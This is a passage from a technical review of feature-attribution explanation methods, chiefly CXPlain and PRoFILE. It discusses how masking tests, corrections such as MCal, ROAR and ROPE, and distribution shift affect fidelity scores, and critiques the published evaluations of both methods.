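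Comparing two random masks gives stronger evidence, because neither contains any information about the model. Song and colleagues removed half of each image in a set of bird photographs. Retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed a single rectangle. With 90% removed, accuracy was 62% and 5%. Among real attribution methods, too, the smoothness of the masks predicted most of the differences in ROAR accuracy. Song and colleagues therefore recommend reporting smoothness alongside the score.

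CXPlain's image blocks and PRoFILE's superpixels are connected areas, so in ROAR the two methods would probably beat one that selects scattered pixels, even if their scores were no more faithful. A fair random ranking to compare them with would shuffle blocks or superpixels of the same size.

### Training the predictor on masked inputs

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, by Hase, Xie and Bansal, begins by rejecting part of Hooker and colleagues' argument. They say that when a single trained model's confidence falls after its input features are replaced, the replacement is undoubtedly the cause. In their view, asking what the model would have done if masked inputs had been familiar is asking about a different model.

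They still see a problem because people expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from its data. Suppose a language model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and an explanation replaces each word with a special mask symbol that never appeared in training. Every masked input is then the same, and the model's output for it depends largely on the random numbers that training started from and on the developer's settings. Every explanation compares the model's output for a word with that arbitrary output.

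Hase and colleagues propose making masked inputs familiar by training the model on them. In each training step, they add a copy of every text with only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words left, chosen at random, and keep the original label. This lowered accuracy on unmasked texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. When they removed random words, accuracy was up to 22.9 points higher than for models trained without these copies.

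They also compared five ways of removing words. For ordinary models, the best two were replacing the word with the special mask symbol and telling the network to ignore it. Averaging predictions over plausible replacement words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. After training on masked texts, the differences between the options they retested almost vanished. This result addresses the instability that Picard and colleagues found, but it comes from text models and may not carry over to images.

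Training on masked texts also changed the explanations' scores. One of the explanation methods used by Hase and colleagues tries many random sets of words and keeps the set with the best score. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages, its comprehensiveness was 55.8 points for ordinary models and 31.6 for those trained on masked texts. Unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find a set of words whose removal pushes the model's confidence to an extreme. Hase and colleagues warn against preferring ordinary models because they seem easier to explain.

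Unlike ROAR, this remedy can grade one explanation of one prediction. It also tests the same model it explains. Hase and colleagues object that EVAL-X doesn't, because it trains a separate network on masked inputs to grade explanations. But the remedy requires the developer to change the predictor before using it. A hospital that retrains its flu model on masked records will get faithful explanations of the new model, not of the one that made last year's diagnoses. Hase and colleagues also say they can't guarantee that training on masked texts removes all influence of the random starting point.

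### Correcting the predictor's outputs

A remedy that takes less computation is to correct the predictor's outputs on masked inputs without changing the predictor. Sridhar and colleagues focus on missingness bias, a systematic drift towards certain classes when features are missing, such as towards "healthy" in the brain scans. They measure it by comparing how often the predictor chooses each class on masked and whole inputs, so the bias is zero when the frequencies match.

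The MCal method replaces the predictor's raw class scores, z, with Wz + b. W and b are trained on pairs of whole and masked inputs to make the corrected answer on the masked input match the original answer on the whole one. For two classes, W and b contain only six numbers in total, and training can always find the values that best fit the training pairs. Using a separate correction for each share of missing features works better than using a single one for all.

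Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on medical images, medical questions and patient records. It often reduced the bias more than retraining the predictor, though retraining did better on the brain scans. They conclude that the bias is often superficial. The method is practical because it needs only the predictor's raw scores, not access to its internals. But with a thousand classes it would have to fit about a million numbers, so the correction could overfit without further restrictions.

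The bias measure covers only overall class frequencies. A predictor could misclassify half of its masked tumour scans as healthy and an equal number of masked healthy scans as tumours, and still have a bias of zero. A low value therefore doesn't prove that the importance scores for any one scan are right. Sridhar and colleagues also report better sufficiency scores for LIME and SHAP after correcting the predictor, but Hase and colleagues' warning applies here too, because changing the predictor can change the scores without making the explanations more faithful.

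MCal also slightly changes what the removal test measures. The corrected output is an estimate of the predictor's output for the whole scan, based on its output for the visible part. This estimate may be closer to what a doctor means by missing information, but it is no longer the predictor's own output.

### High scores by another route

Even a perfect insertion score can mislead. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) searched directly for the best-scoring maps on images, as Zhou and Shah had done for text, and then looked inside the network.

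Their method adjusts a set of nested masks to make the predicted class as strong as possible when 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the image is missing. With a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet photographs, it reached an insertion area of 0.849, compared with 0.566 for the best established method. Its deletion area was 0.207, the worst of the methods they tested.

To find out how the optimised maps achieved their high insertion score, Zhang and McMillan identified the internal channels that supported the prediction on the whole image. They switched off channels one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowered the class probability most, until that probability had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels still off. The optimised maps kept 82% of their score on ResNet-50 and 79% on VGG-16, while the comparison methods kept 36% to 46%. Switching off the same number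 of random channels made almost no difference. The optimised masks therefore raised the class probability through parts of the network that had contributed less to the original prediction, which Zhang and McMillan call pathway rerouting.

A second check started from an entirely black image, which had no object to reveal. The search still found ways to arrange its masks against coloured backgrounds so that the network predicted the requested class for 92.8% to 100% of classes, depending on the convolutional network.

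Zhang and McMillan then added a rule, ClipGrad, that blocks adjustments that push an internal value further from its value on the whole image. The strictest version lowered the success rate on black images to 0.1%. Its insertion area on ResNet-50 was 0.590, still slightly above that of the best established method but far below that of the unrestricted search, so most of the apparent improvement had depended on rerouting.

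The evidence is weaker for transformers, where the patch-removal version of the switching-off test did not separate the optimised maps from two established methods, although the black-image test did. The results also depend on which channels the tester removes and how. Zhang and McMillan set no threshold above which an explanation counts as unfaithful.

CXPlain and PRoFILE don't search for masks that maximise an insertion score, so they have less opportunity to exploit the network in this way. But a high insertion score doesn't rule out such exploitation. Anyone with access to the predictor's channels could run the same check on either method's explanations.

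### Controlling how much information remains

Tests that remove words entirely can produce very unnatural text. Soft tests for language models are meant to reduce this problem by using each word's attribution score as its probability of being kept. A word with a score of 0.9 has a 90% chance of staying; otherwise, the test sets its internal representation to zero. The test then measures how much the model's next-word predictions change.

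Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this test favors methods that give high scores overall, whether or not the high scores are on the right words. On film reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 words, while several gradient methods kept about 20. The random scores got a better sufficiency grade, 0.132 against about 0.087, because the model had more text to work with.

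Their solution raises every score to the same power, chosen so that the average probability of keeping a word reaches a fixed target. For example, squaring scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which lowers the average from 0.5 to 0.36. The words keep the same ranking by score, and the tester can compare methods at many targets.

With this control, random scores had the worst average sufficiency on both language models in the main tests. But on comprehensiveness, random scores averaged 0.779 on Llama 3.1, better than three of the eight attribution methods. On one dataset of film-review sentences, most methods beat random scores on sufficiency only when the test kept more than half the words.

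The control would matter a great deal for CXPlain because its shares add up to 1, so the original soft test would keep one word on average from a text of any length. PRoFILE's ranking-trained scores have no fixed scale and would first need converting to values between 0 and 1, and the conversion chosen would affect the result. Fixing the average makes the comparison fairer, but Huang and Chan note that the altered texts may still differ from anything the model normally receives.

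### An error predictor trained only on whole inputs

PRoFILE's loss estimator is not trained on masked inputs, so masking can cause errors in both the estimator and the predictor. These remedies were developed without tests on loss estimators, so their likely effects have to be inferred from how the estimator works.

A better replacement value is the easiest remedy to try, because PRoFILE can change it without retraining. For photographs, ROAD's interpolation would make the masked copies less unfamiliar. Picard and colleagues' neutral image is less certain to help. It suppresses activity in the predictor's last hidden layer, but the loss estimator also uses earlier layers, which may respond strongly to the image. A developer could look for an image that suppresses activity in all of these layers.

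MCal would help CXPlain more than it would help PRoFILE. CXPlain's targets come from the predictor's outputs, so correcting those outputs before computing the losses would also correct the targets. PRoFILE's estimator uses the predictor's hidden layers, which MCal doesn't change, so the estimator would need its own correction, fitted to the predictor's actual losses on masked examples with known labels.

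ROAR could test PRoFILE's rankings, but it would take a lot of computation because it requires an explanation for every training image. With 196 blocks per image, explaining ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would take about 251 million passes through the predictor and estimator. CXPlain's explanation model would need one pass per image. ROAR's results would show whether the selected blocks contain information about the class, but not whether the estimator's estimates of the predictor's losses were correct.

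Training on masked inputs is the most direct remedy. PRoFILE already trains its predictor and estimator together, so a developer could add masked copies of the training inputs with their original labels, and the estimator would learn from real losses on them. PRoFILE would then be less flexible about the replacement value, since both networks would have been trained only with particular values.

Masked training could also reduce the error caused when masking turns one class into another. If a grey patch covers the left side of an 8, a predictor trained with such patches can learn that the digit might be an 8 or a 3. Its probability for 8 would move towards 0.5, and the estimated loss would rise, as it should. This works only if the mask is recognisable, so it would not help on MNIST if the masked pixels were set to zero, the background colour.

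Developers who have labelled examples can check the estimator before choosing a remedy by masking each feature and comparing the predictor's actual change in loss with the estimated change. If the two differ, the estimator is wrong. If they agree but both vary sharply with the replacement value, the problem is more likely to be how the predictor responds to masked inputs, and a more accurate estimator would reproduce it.

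## What did the published tests of CXPlain and PRoFILE find?

Schwab and Karlen tested CXPlain, and Thiagarajan and colleagues tested PRoFILE, by measuring how much the log-odds dropped after masking the top-ranked features. In Schwab and Karlen's tests, CXPlain matched or beat every other method. In the PRoFILE tests a year later, CXPlain was among the methods that PRoFILE beat. Other researchers have since tested CXPlain, with mixed results, but there seems to be no independent test of PRoFILE.

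### CXPlain on digits and animals

Schwab and Karlen's first test used their network for telling 8s from 3s. The second used a network that tells gorillas from zebras in ImageNet photographs with 96.73% accuracy. In each test they explained 100 images and divided every image into 196 blocks, so masking the top 10% of a digit removed about 20 blocks, and masking the top 30% of a photograph removed about 59. Where a method scored individual pixels, they added up its scores within each block.

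On the photographs, CXPlain had significantly larger drops than LIME, the best of the other methods (p < 0.01). On the digits, it roughly tied with DeepSHAP. CXPlain did significantly better on the digits when its explanation model was a U-net rather than a plain multilayer network (p < 0.001). Simple gradients and Integrated Gradients did relatively badly in both tests. Only the photograph test included a random ranking.

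Schwab and Karlen plot the drops without listing their values. The digit plot runs from 0 to 30 and the photograph plot from −5 to 2.5. A drop of 10 can take a probability from 0.993 to 0.007, so the largest digit drops mostly reflect how extreme the network's probabilities were. A negative drop means that masking raised the output being tracked. This could result from a bad explanation or, if Schwab and Karlen tracked the same class for every photograph, from a picture of the other animal.

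The significance test (Mann–Whitney–Wilcoxon) treats the scores of two methods as separate groups, although both methods probably explained the same 100 images. Comparing the methods image by image would usually detect smaller differences and show how often CXPlain did better than LIME. Each experiment also used only one trained predictor, so the results could be specific to that network.

Almost all of the explanations were for correct predictions. At the accuracies above, a random sample of 100 digits has about a one in seven chance of including any errors, and a sample of 100 photographs would include about three errors. The tests therefore show little about wrong predictions, where an error-based score differs most from an output-based one. A conference reviewer of Schwab and Karlen's paper expected explanations to be most useful for wrong predictions, and doubted that the explanation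 model would match the predictor on them.

Another reviewer suspected that the log-odds drop was closer to CXPlain's training objective than to those of the competing methods, and asked for a justification or a different measure. The suspicion was reasonable, since CXPlain learns from the effect of masking each block. The published paper keeps the log-odds drop, following a test designed by Shrikumar and colleagues.

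Schwab and Karlen also explained a random forest that classified Twitter messages as positive or negative with 76.32% accuracy. They inspected the explanations by eye and found that words with positive or negative connotations had high scores. This is evidence that the explanations are plausible, but the forest may have relied on other words, especially for the roughly one quarter of messages it got wrong.

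### How much time CXPlain saves

Explaining 100 photographs took CXPlain about 34 seconds, LIME about 8,400 and SHAP about 9,200. On 100 digits, CXPlain took about 30 seconds, SHAP 374 and LIME 509. The gradient methods were about as fast as CXPlain.

These times exclude training, which took another 372 seconds for the photographs and 499 for the digits with a U-net. With training included, CXPlain is still about 20 times faster than LIME on 100 photographs, but slower than both LIME and SHAP on 100 digits. Computing the training targets also takes time. MNIST has 11,982 training images of 8s and 3s, so their targets require about 2.4 million predictor calls, while LIME used one million to explain the 100 test digits.

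How much time CXPlain saves therefore depends on how many explanations a user needs. Jethani and colleagues found that SHAP took 454 minutes to explain 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,090 minutes to explain 1,000 Imagenette images. At those speeds, CXPlain takes less time overall, including training, only after about 1,200 explanations on CIFAR-10 and about 85 on Imagenette, so a developer who needs to explain a dozen predictions would finish sooner with SHAP.

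### CXPlain's uncertainty estimates

An uncertainty estimate is useful if its intervals are wide where the scores are wrong. To test whether CXPlain's intervals are, Schwab and Karlen ranked the pixels of 100 digits by their actual log-odds drops and compared that ranking with CXPlain's. If a pixel's true rank is 3rd and CXPlain ranks it 10th, its rank error is 7. They then correlated the rank errors with the widths of CXPlain's 90% intervals.

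Even ensembles of five explanation models gave significantly higher correlations than random uncertainty estimates. Ensembles of 100 did significantly better than ensembles of five.

The test covered only the 2.5% of pixels with the largest true drops, which is about 20 pixels per digit. CXPlain gives all four pixels in a 2 × 2 block the same score, so those 20 pixels could represent as few as five separate scores. This makes the correlation for any one digit very uncertain, though results from 100 digits are more reliable. The test also left out pixels with small true drops, so it can't show whether CXPlain gives a wide interval to an unimportant pixel that it wrongly ranks near the top. Users would probably care most about this kind of mistake, because it puts a false reason in the explanation.

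*Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (2022) reports a less favourable test on six datasets. The researchers trained classifiers with increasing amounts of regularisation, which makes a model simpler, and expected the average uncertainty of the explanations to fall. They ran nine such series, with different datasets and kinds of regularisation. CXPlain's average uncertainty did not fall steadily in any of them, and on census data it rose slightly, from 0.064 to 0.069. The average uncertainty of the researchers' own method, GPEC, fell in all nine, though only very slightly on CIFAR-10.

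GPEC had an advantage because it is designed to give higher uncertainty near a complicated decision boundary (the border between inputs that a classifier puts in different classes). CXPlain's intervals measure how much the scores depend on the sample used to train the explanation model. They can be informative about rank errors within a digit without responding to the shape of the boundary. A narrow CXPlain interval therefore doesn't support the conclusion that a slightly different patient would get the same explanation, though a doctor might read it that way.

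CXPlain computes its uncertainty estimates quickly, though. For 100 MNIST images, it took about 10 seconds, while BayesSHAP, a version of SHAP with built-in uncertainty, took nearly 12 hours.

### Independent tests of CXPlain's scores

The largest independent comparison comes from Jethani and colleagues' tests of FastSHAP. In each of 1,000 images, they removed or restored blocks in order of importance and measured how often a second network still chose the class that the original predictor had chosen. They had trained this network to reproduce the predictor's outputs from partly masked images. The table gives the areas under the resulting curves (smaller is better for deletion, larger for insertion).

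| | Deletion, CIFAR-10 | Insertion, CIFAR-10 | Deletion, Imagenette | Insertion, Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| SHAP with a surrogate | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| CXPlain | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
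| SmoothGrad | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

CXPlain ranked fifth of eight on deletion for CIFAR-10 and third for Imagenette. It ranked last on insertion for both datasets, although several of the gaps on Imagenette are small enough to be due to chance. Measuring log-odds instead of accuracy gave nearly the same ranking.

In the deletion test, CXPlain clearly beat SHAP and DeepSHAP. This supports Schwab and Karlen's finding with ten times as many images and a different predictor. In the insertion test, CXPlain did worse than both. One likely reason is that its targets come from removing one block from a whole image. An insertion test starts with an almost empty image, where adding a block can have a very different effect.

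The comparison may be somewhat unfair to CXPlain. FastSHAP learned its scores from a surrogate, a network trained on partly masked images much like the grading network was. Ordinary SHAP improved a lot when Jethani and colleagues gave it the same surrogate. On CIFAR-10, its deletion area fell from 0.64 to 0.54 and its insertion area rose from 0.78 to 0.86. CXPlain might also improve if its targets came from such a network. The comparison also lacks a random ranking.

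*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) compares the stability of CXPlain, SHAP and RISE. It measures stability by astuteness, the probability that the explanations of two nearby inputs differ by no more than a fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs. CXPlain was the most stable and RISE the least.

Stability of this kind doesn't establish fidelity, because a method that gave every input the same explanation would be perfectly stable. The measure also depends on the scale of the scores, so dividing them all by ten makes every difference ten times smaller. And CXPlain's explanation model doesn't run the predictor when it explains an input, so its scores may hardly change where the predictor's behaviour changes abruptly, and a less stable explanation would be more faithful there.

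### PRoFILE on familiar data

Thiagarajan and colleagues first tested PRoFILE on data like its training data. They used small images of handwritten digits from the UCI repository, four OpenML datasets (Kropt, Letter Image Recognition, Pokerhand and RBF) and CIFAR-10. They kept about 10% of the UCI and OpenML examples for testing (roughly 180 of the 1,797 digits), but used only 50 CIFAR-10 test images to keep the slower methods manageable. They compared PRoFILE with LIME, SHAP and CXPlain, using DeepSHAP on datasets where LIME and SHAP would have taken too long.

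PRoFILE had larger log-odds drops than the methods it was compared with on all six datasets. Its two training objectives, pairwise ranking and dropout calibration, performed about equally well, so a developer could choose between them based on other needs, such as whether the scores must be comparable across inputs.

Thiagarajan and colleagues plot medians and quartiles but give no table of values. They describe CXPlain's fidelity as significantly lower than PRoFILE's but report no significance test. With 50 images, a 95% confidence interval for a median runs from about the 18th to the 33rd smallest value, so a modest lead on CIFAR-10 alone could be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for a lead on all six datasets.

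The cause of PRoFILE's lead is harder to determine. CXPlain's explanation model predicts the effect of masking from the unmasked input, whereas PRoFILE runs the predictor on every masked copy, so its scores can reflect the actual effect. Plain occlusion has the same advantage, takes about as many predictor runs and doesn't need a loss estimator.

Thiagarajan and colleagues didn't test occlusion, so PRoFILE may have beaten CXPlain only because it ran the predictor on masked inputs. Its loss estimator may have contributed nothing or even made the ranking slightly worse.

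Thiagarajan and colleagues also don't say which predictor LIME, SHAP and CXPlain explained. Training PRoFILE's loss estimator changes the predictor, so the two versions of PRoFILE come with two different predictors. The other methods could have explained either of these or a third predictor trained in the ordinary way.

This could affect the scores considerably. Suppose masking lowers the probability of the predicted class to 0.3 in two predictors. If the probability started at 0.95 in the first and 0.999 in the second, the log-odds fall by 3.8 and 7.8 respectively. A method that came with the more confident predictor would seem to give much better explanations.

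### PRoFILE on shifted data

The artificial datasets had 5,000 examples each, with normally distributed features. Nested spheres separated the classes, so an example's class depended on its distance from the centre. Thiagarajan and colleagues trained the models on the original data and then explained predictions on two kinds of new data, one with a changed correlation between features and one with the variance of each feature raised from 1 to between 1.25 and 1.75. They repeated the experiment ten times, masked the top 25% of features, and found that PRoFILE did much better than the other methods under both shifts.

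Ten repetitions can be enough to tell two methods apart. If the methods were equally good, one of them would win all ten comparisons only about once in 500 experiments. But the plot shows only medians and error bars, so a reader can't tell how many of the ten comparisons PRoFILE won.

The experiment can't be repeated exactly as published. The published method gives every pair of features the same correlation, drawn at random from between −1 and 1, but almost half of that range is impossible for a large group of features. If A tends to move in the opposite direction to both B and C, then B and C tend to move together, so many features can't all be strongly negatively correlated with one another. For d features, the lowest possible shared correlation is −1/(d − 1), which is −0.11 for 10 features and −0.02 for 50. The original experiment must have handled draws below this limit in a way the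 paper doesn't describe.

The CIFAR-10-C test is more realistic. PRoFILE had larger log-odds drops than the other methods for every type of image damage except glass blur, where the scores were similar. If all the methods explained the same predictor, this is good evidence that PRoFILE was better at finding influential regions in damaged photographs, at least by this measure.

PRoFILE's lead on damaged photographs is weaker evidence for Thiagarajan and colleagues' conclusion that it is more robust. PRoFILE was already ahead on undamaged photographs, so it could lose as much fidelity as the other methods and still be ahead on damaged ones. Showing robustness would require comparing how much each method's fidelity falls, and the log-odds drops on the two sets of photographs are hard to compare because the predictor's confidence also changes.

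Thiagarajan and colleagues give only examples for the shift from MNIST to USPS digits. In each one, masking the 5% of pixels that PRoFILE ranked highest in an 8 made the network predict another digit. The examples show that PRoFILE can find influential pixels in unfamiliar handwriting, but not how often it does so or whether another method would do better. In other examples, which show a boat and a dog under different kinds of image damage, PRoFILE marked the boat's hull and the dog's mouth as important every time except under glass blur. This consistency does not show that the explanations are faithful, though people find such explanations convincing. Damage may lead the predictor to use different parts of the image, and a faithful explanation should then change.

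### Higher estimated losses on damaged images

Thiagarajan and colleagues also checked how the loss estimator responds to shifted data. They gave it 500 CIFAR-10 images with five types of damage at increasing severity. For each type, the average estimated loss rose with every increase in severity. On USPS, the 8s with the lowest estimated losses looked like typical MNIST digits, while those with the highest had unusual shapes.

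A developer could use the average estimate as a warning that incoming images have become harder for the predictor. The predictor's entropy might give the same warning, but the test didn't include it.

The rise doesn't show that the estimator ranks the features within an image correctly, because the check compares only whole images. In this invented example, blur makes a photograph of a dog harder to classify:

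| | True loss, mild blur | Estimated loss, mild blur | True loss, heavy blur | Estimated loss, heavy blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Head masked | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Grass masked | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

The estimate for the whole photograph rises from 0.3 to 1.1, almost exactly as it should. But the estimator ranks the grass above the head at both levels of blur, although the head is far more important by the true losses. In an extreme case, an estimator could respond only to blur. Its average estimate would rise perfectly with severity, but every feature would have an importance close to zero.

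An estimator that is good at detecting unfamiliar images could even make the explanations worse. Blacking out a patch of plain sky might produce a more unfamiliar image than blacking out the dog's dark nose. If the estimator responds to that unfamiliarity, the explanation will rank the sky above the nose, regardless of which one the predictor used.

An average can also hide mistakes on individual images. As the damage gets worse, the estimate could fall for 100 of the 500 images, and the average would still rise if the estimates for the other 400 increased enough.

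### What a fair rerun would include

PRoFILE outperformed LIME, SHAP and CXPlain on the log-odds drop in enough datasets to make the result believable for that measure. The experiments don't show that estimating the loss caused the lead, or that PRoFILE would also lead in an insertion test, which Thiagarajan and colleagues did not report. Such a test is worth running because CXPlain, which also masks one feature at a time, had poor insertion scores in Jethani and colleagues' tests.

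A rerun should use every method to explain the same predictor, then repeat the comparison with a predictor trained without a loss estimator attached. PRoFILE's estimator would need to be trained afterward from that second predictor's hidden layers, which would also show whether a hospital could add PRoFILE to a model it already has. Training each predictor several times would show how much the results vary.

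These additional comparisons would answer most of the open questions:

| Comparison | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Direct occlusion of the predictor | Does the loss estimator improve on simply watching the output? |
| Change in entropy | Does it add anything to the predictor's own probabilities? |
| Random order of the same superpixels | How much of the score would any ranking earn? |
| Insertion as well as deletion | Does the lead depend on starting from a whole image? |
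| A different replacement value in the test | Does the lead depend on using zeros for both explaining and grading? |
| Wrong predictions reported separately | Do error-based scores help to find the source of mistakes? |

CIFAR-10-C and USPS have true labels, so a tester could also compare PRoFILE's ranking with the actual changes in loss on shifted data. Publishing scores for each image, not just medians, would let other researchers compare methods image by image.

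This would take little computation. A single run of the predictor and estimator on a masked image gives the output needed for occlusion, the probabilities for entropy and the estimated loss for PRoFILE. With 196 regions per image, ranking the regions of 1,000 images by all three methods would take 197,000 runs. LIME would take 500,000 runs for 50 images at the settings Schwab and Karlen used.

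## Why do explanations and their fidelity scores change when the data shift?

Suppose a hospital opens a second clinic, and its flu model's explanations look different there although the model is the same. The model may rely on different symptoms for patients like these, in which case the explanations should change and doctors should read them. Or the explanation method may have learned relationships that held only among the old patients, in which case it needs refitting. If only the fidelity scores have changed, the explanations may be as good as before, because removal tests give different scores on different data even for a random ranking.

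### The predictor's behaviour on new inputs

A trained predictor can rely on different features for different inputs. If the flu model uses headache for adults but not for children, headache's average importance will rise when a clinic starts seeing more adults.

A predictor also applies what it learned in training to unfamiliar data. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, compared three classifiers on a grocery review that called a product delicious and good value. The explanation for the classifier trained on grocery reviews highlighted "delicious" most, while those for two classifiers trained on music products highlighted "good" and "would recommend". If those highlights are faithful, the music classifiers were relying on general words of praise.

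Explanations can also change because the explanation method itself uses the data. *Explanation Shift* (2023) gives the example of a linear model with two features that are independent in the old data and correlated in the new, though each keeps the same average and spread. The example uses a version of SHAP that replaces a hidden feature with its expected value given the visible one, so the new correlation changes the explanations.

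Suppose the model adds two features, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a patient has the values 2 and 0. If the features are independent, their scores are 2 and 0. If their correlation is 0.5, the scores are 2.5 and −0.5, because the expected second value for a patient whose first value is 2 is now 1, and this patient's is 0. The model's output is 2 in both cases. Masking with a fixed zero would give scores of 2 and 0 in both cases, so comparing explanations requires knowing whether the replacement values changed with the data.

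Explanations can reveal a shift that does not show up in the model's output. In *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), a model learns to add two features, one between 0 and 1 and the other between 1 and 2. In the new data, the two ranges swap. A statistical test on 50,000 samples did not detect a difference between the old and new predictions. But measured against the old averages, the first feature's mean contribution rises from 0 to 1, and the second's falls from 0 to −1. The model is still correct because the right answer is still the sum, so a change in explanations is a reason to look at the data but not proof of a mistake.

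### An explainer fitted to old data

*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) shows how a shift can reveal that a surrogate uses the wrong feature, like the earlier surrogate that used headache in place of sneezing. In the paper's example, the predictor returns 1 when feature x₂ is at least zero and ignores feature x₁. The two features are perfectly correlated in the old data, so an explanation that uses x₁ has perfect fidelity on that data.

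If the features become independent, and each is equally likely to be positive or negative, the agreement falls to 50%, the same as tossing a coin. For normally distributed features with an average of zero, the agreement at any correlation ρ is ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π:

| Correlation | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 100% | 80% | 67% | 60% | 50% |

The same fall in correlation causes a larger loss when the features start out nearly identical. A fall from 1.0 to 0.8 causes a loss of 20 percentage points, while a fall from 0.5 to 0.3 causes a loss of 7.

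Lakkaraju and colleagues' remedy is ROPE, short for "RObust Post hoc Explanations". An ordinary surrogate minimises its average disagreement with the predictor on the training data. ROPE minimises the disagreement under the worst shift in a chosen set:

minimise over E: the maximum over δ in Δ of the average of ℓ(E(x + δ), B(x + δ))

Here E is the explanation, B is the predictor, ℓ measures their disagreement, and δ is an amount added to the features of every input. The set Δ limits how far any one feature can move and how far all of them can move in total. In the two-feature example, adding 1 to x₂ alone exposes the wrong explanation, because the predictor then outputs 1 for inputs with x₁ between −1 and 0, while the explanation outputs 0. An explanation that uses x₂ agrees with the predictor under any shift.

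Finding the worst shift for a whole dataset is hard, so ROPE finds the worst one for each input separately and averages the results. This can only overestimate the effect of the shift. If moving a feature up makes the explanation fail on half the inputs and moving it down makes it fail on the other half, the worst common shift gives 50% disagreement, but the separate shifts give 100%. An advantage of shifting inputs separately is that it can also change the correlations between features, which a common shift can't.

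Lakkaraju and colleagues prove that if the average worst-case error is at most ε, then moving any single feature by an allowed amount changes the explanation's output and the predictor's output by amounts that differ by at most 2ε on average. Ordinary fidelity does not guarantee this. An explanation that relies on the wrong feature could not satisfy this bound with a small ε.

ROPE was tested on a five-layer neural network, using data on bail defendants, school students and patients. In each case, the explanations were fitted in one place and tested in another, such as a second state or county. Fidelity was the share of inputs on which the explanation and the network gave the same answer. MUSE, one of the comparison methods, summarises a whole predictor as a set of rules.

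| | Bail, old → new | Students, old → new | Patients, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| ROPE, one logistic model | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.68 |
| ROPE, several rule sets | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

ROPE with several rule sets had the highest fidelity in every column. The single logistic model's fidelity fell the least, but it started low and was no better than LIME's on the new data. A small drop in fidelity is therefore not enough to recommend an explanation.

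The comparison puts LIME and SHAP at a disadvantage because both normally compute a fresh explanation for each new input. Lakkaraju and colleagues instead took a few of each method's local explanations from the old data and applied the nearest one to each new input, so the table shows how much fidelity is lost by reusing old explanations.

ROPE also did best in a test where the correct weights were known. Lakkaraju and colleagues used a logistic regression on the bail data as the predictor and compared its weights with those of explanations fitted to the shifted data. The distance between the weights was 2.69 for ROPE, 4.28 for SHAP and 4.37 for LIME.

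ROPE protects only against the shifts in the set Δ, which the developer has to choose before seeing the new data. A larger set covers more shifts but makes the explanation fit inputs that may never occur.

CXPlain is as vulnerable to shift as a reused surrogate, because its explanation model never runs the predictor on a new input. PRoFILE runs the predictor on new inputs, but unlike occlusion, which has nothing to refit, it scores the results with a loss estimator fitted to old inputs. It outperforms other methods on shifted data, but that doesn't show how much accuracy the estimator lost.

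### Explainers of a network's internals

Research from 2026 found the same weakness in dictionary-based explainers, which describe the values in a network's hidden layer as a combination of a few learned directions. Sparse autoencoders rebuild a layer's output from that same output, while transcoders rebuild the output of part of the network from that part's input. Both learn their directions from the values the network produces on training data.

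Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* that new data make the network use different directions, which the dictionary covers badly. If a dictionary has one direction, and the new numbers all lie along a line at 30 degrees to it, the dictionary misses sin²(30°), or 25%, of their squared length. At 60 degrees it misses 75%. Lim and colleagues call the distance between the two sets of directions the faithfulness gap.

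They trained a small network and a sparse autoencoder, then gradually rotated and stretched the input distribution. The gap and the autoencoder's reconstruction error both grew as the shift became more severe. With a large enough dictionary, the autoencoder's directions still closely matched those the network had used on the old data, so the autoencoder had kept the same directions while the network had switched to others.

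The language-model results are less clear. Lim and colleagues compared training-like text with three kinds of shifted text, but did not increase any of the shifts gradually. These are the gaps for GPT-2 Small, on a scale with a maximum of 11.31:

| | Training-like text | Newer web text | Financial filings | Prompts that induce false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 5.89 | 6.17 | 9.79 | 9.97 |
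| Sparse autoencoder | 9.76 | 9.75 | 10.98 | 10.95 |

The transcoder's gap grew a lot on two kinds of text. The autoencoder's gap was already close to the maximum on familiar text, so it could not grow much.

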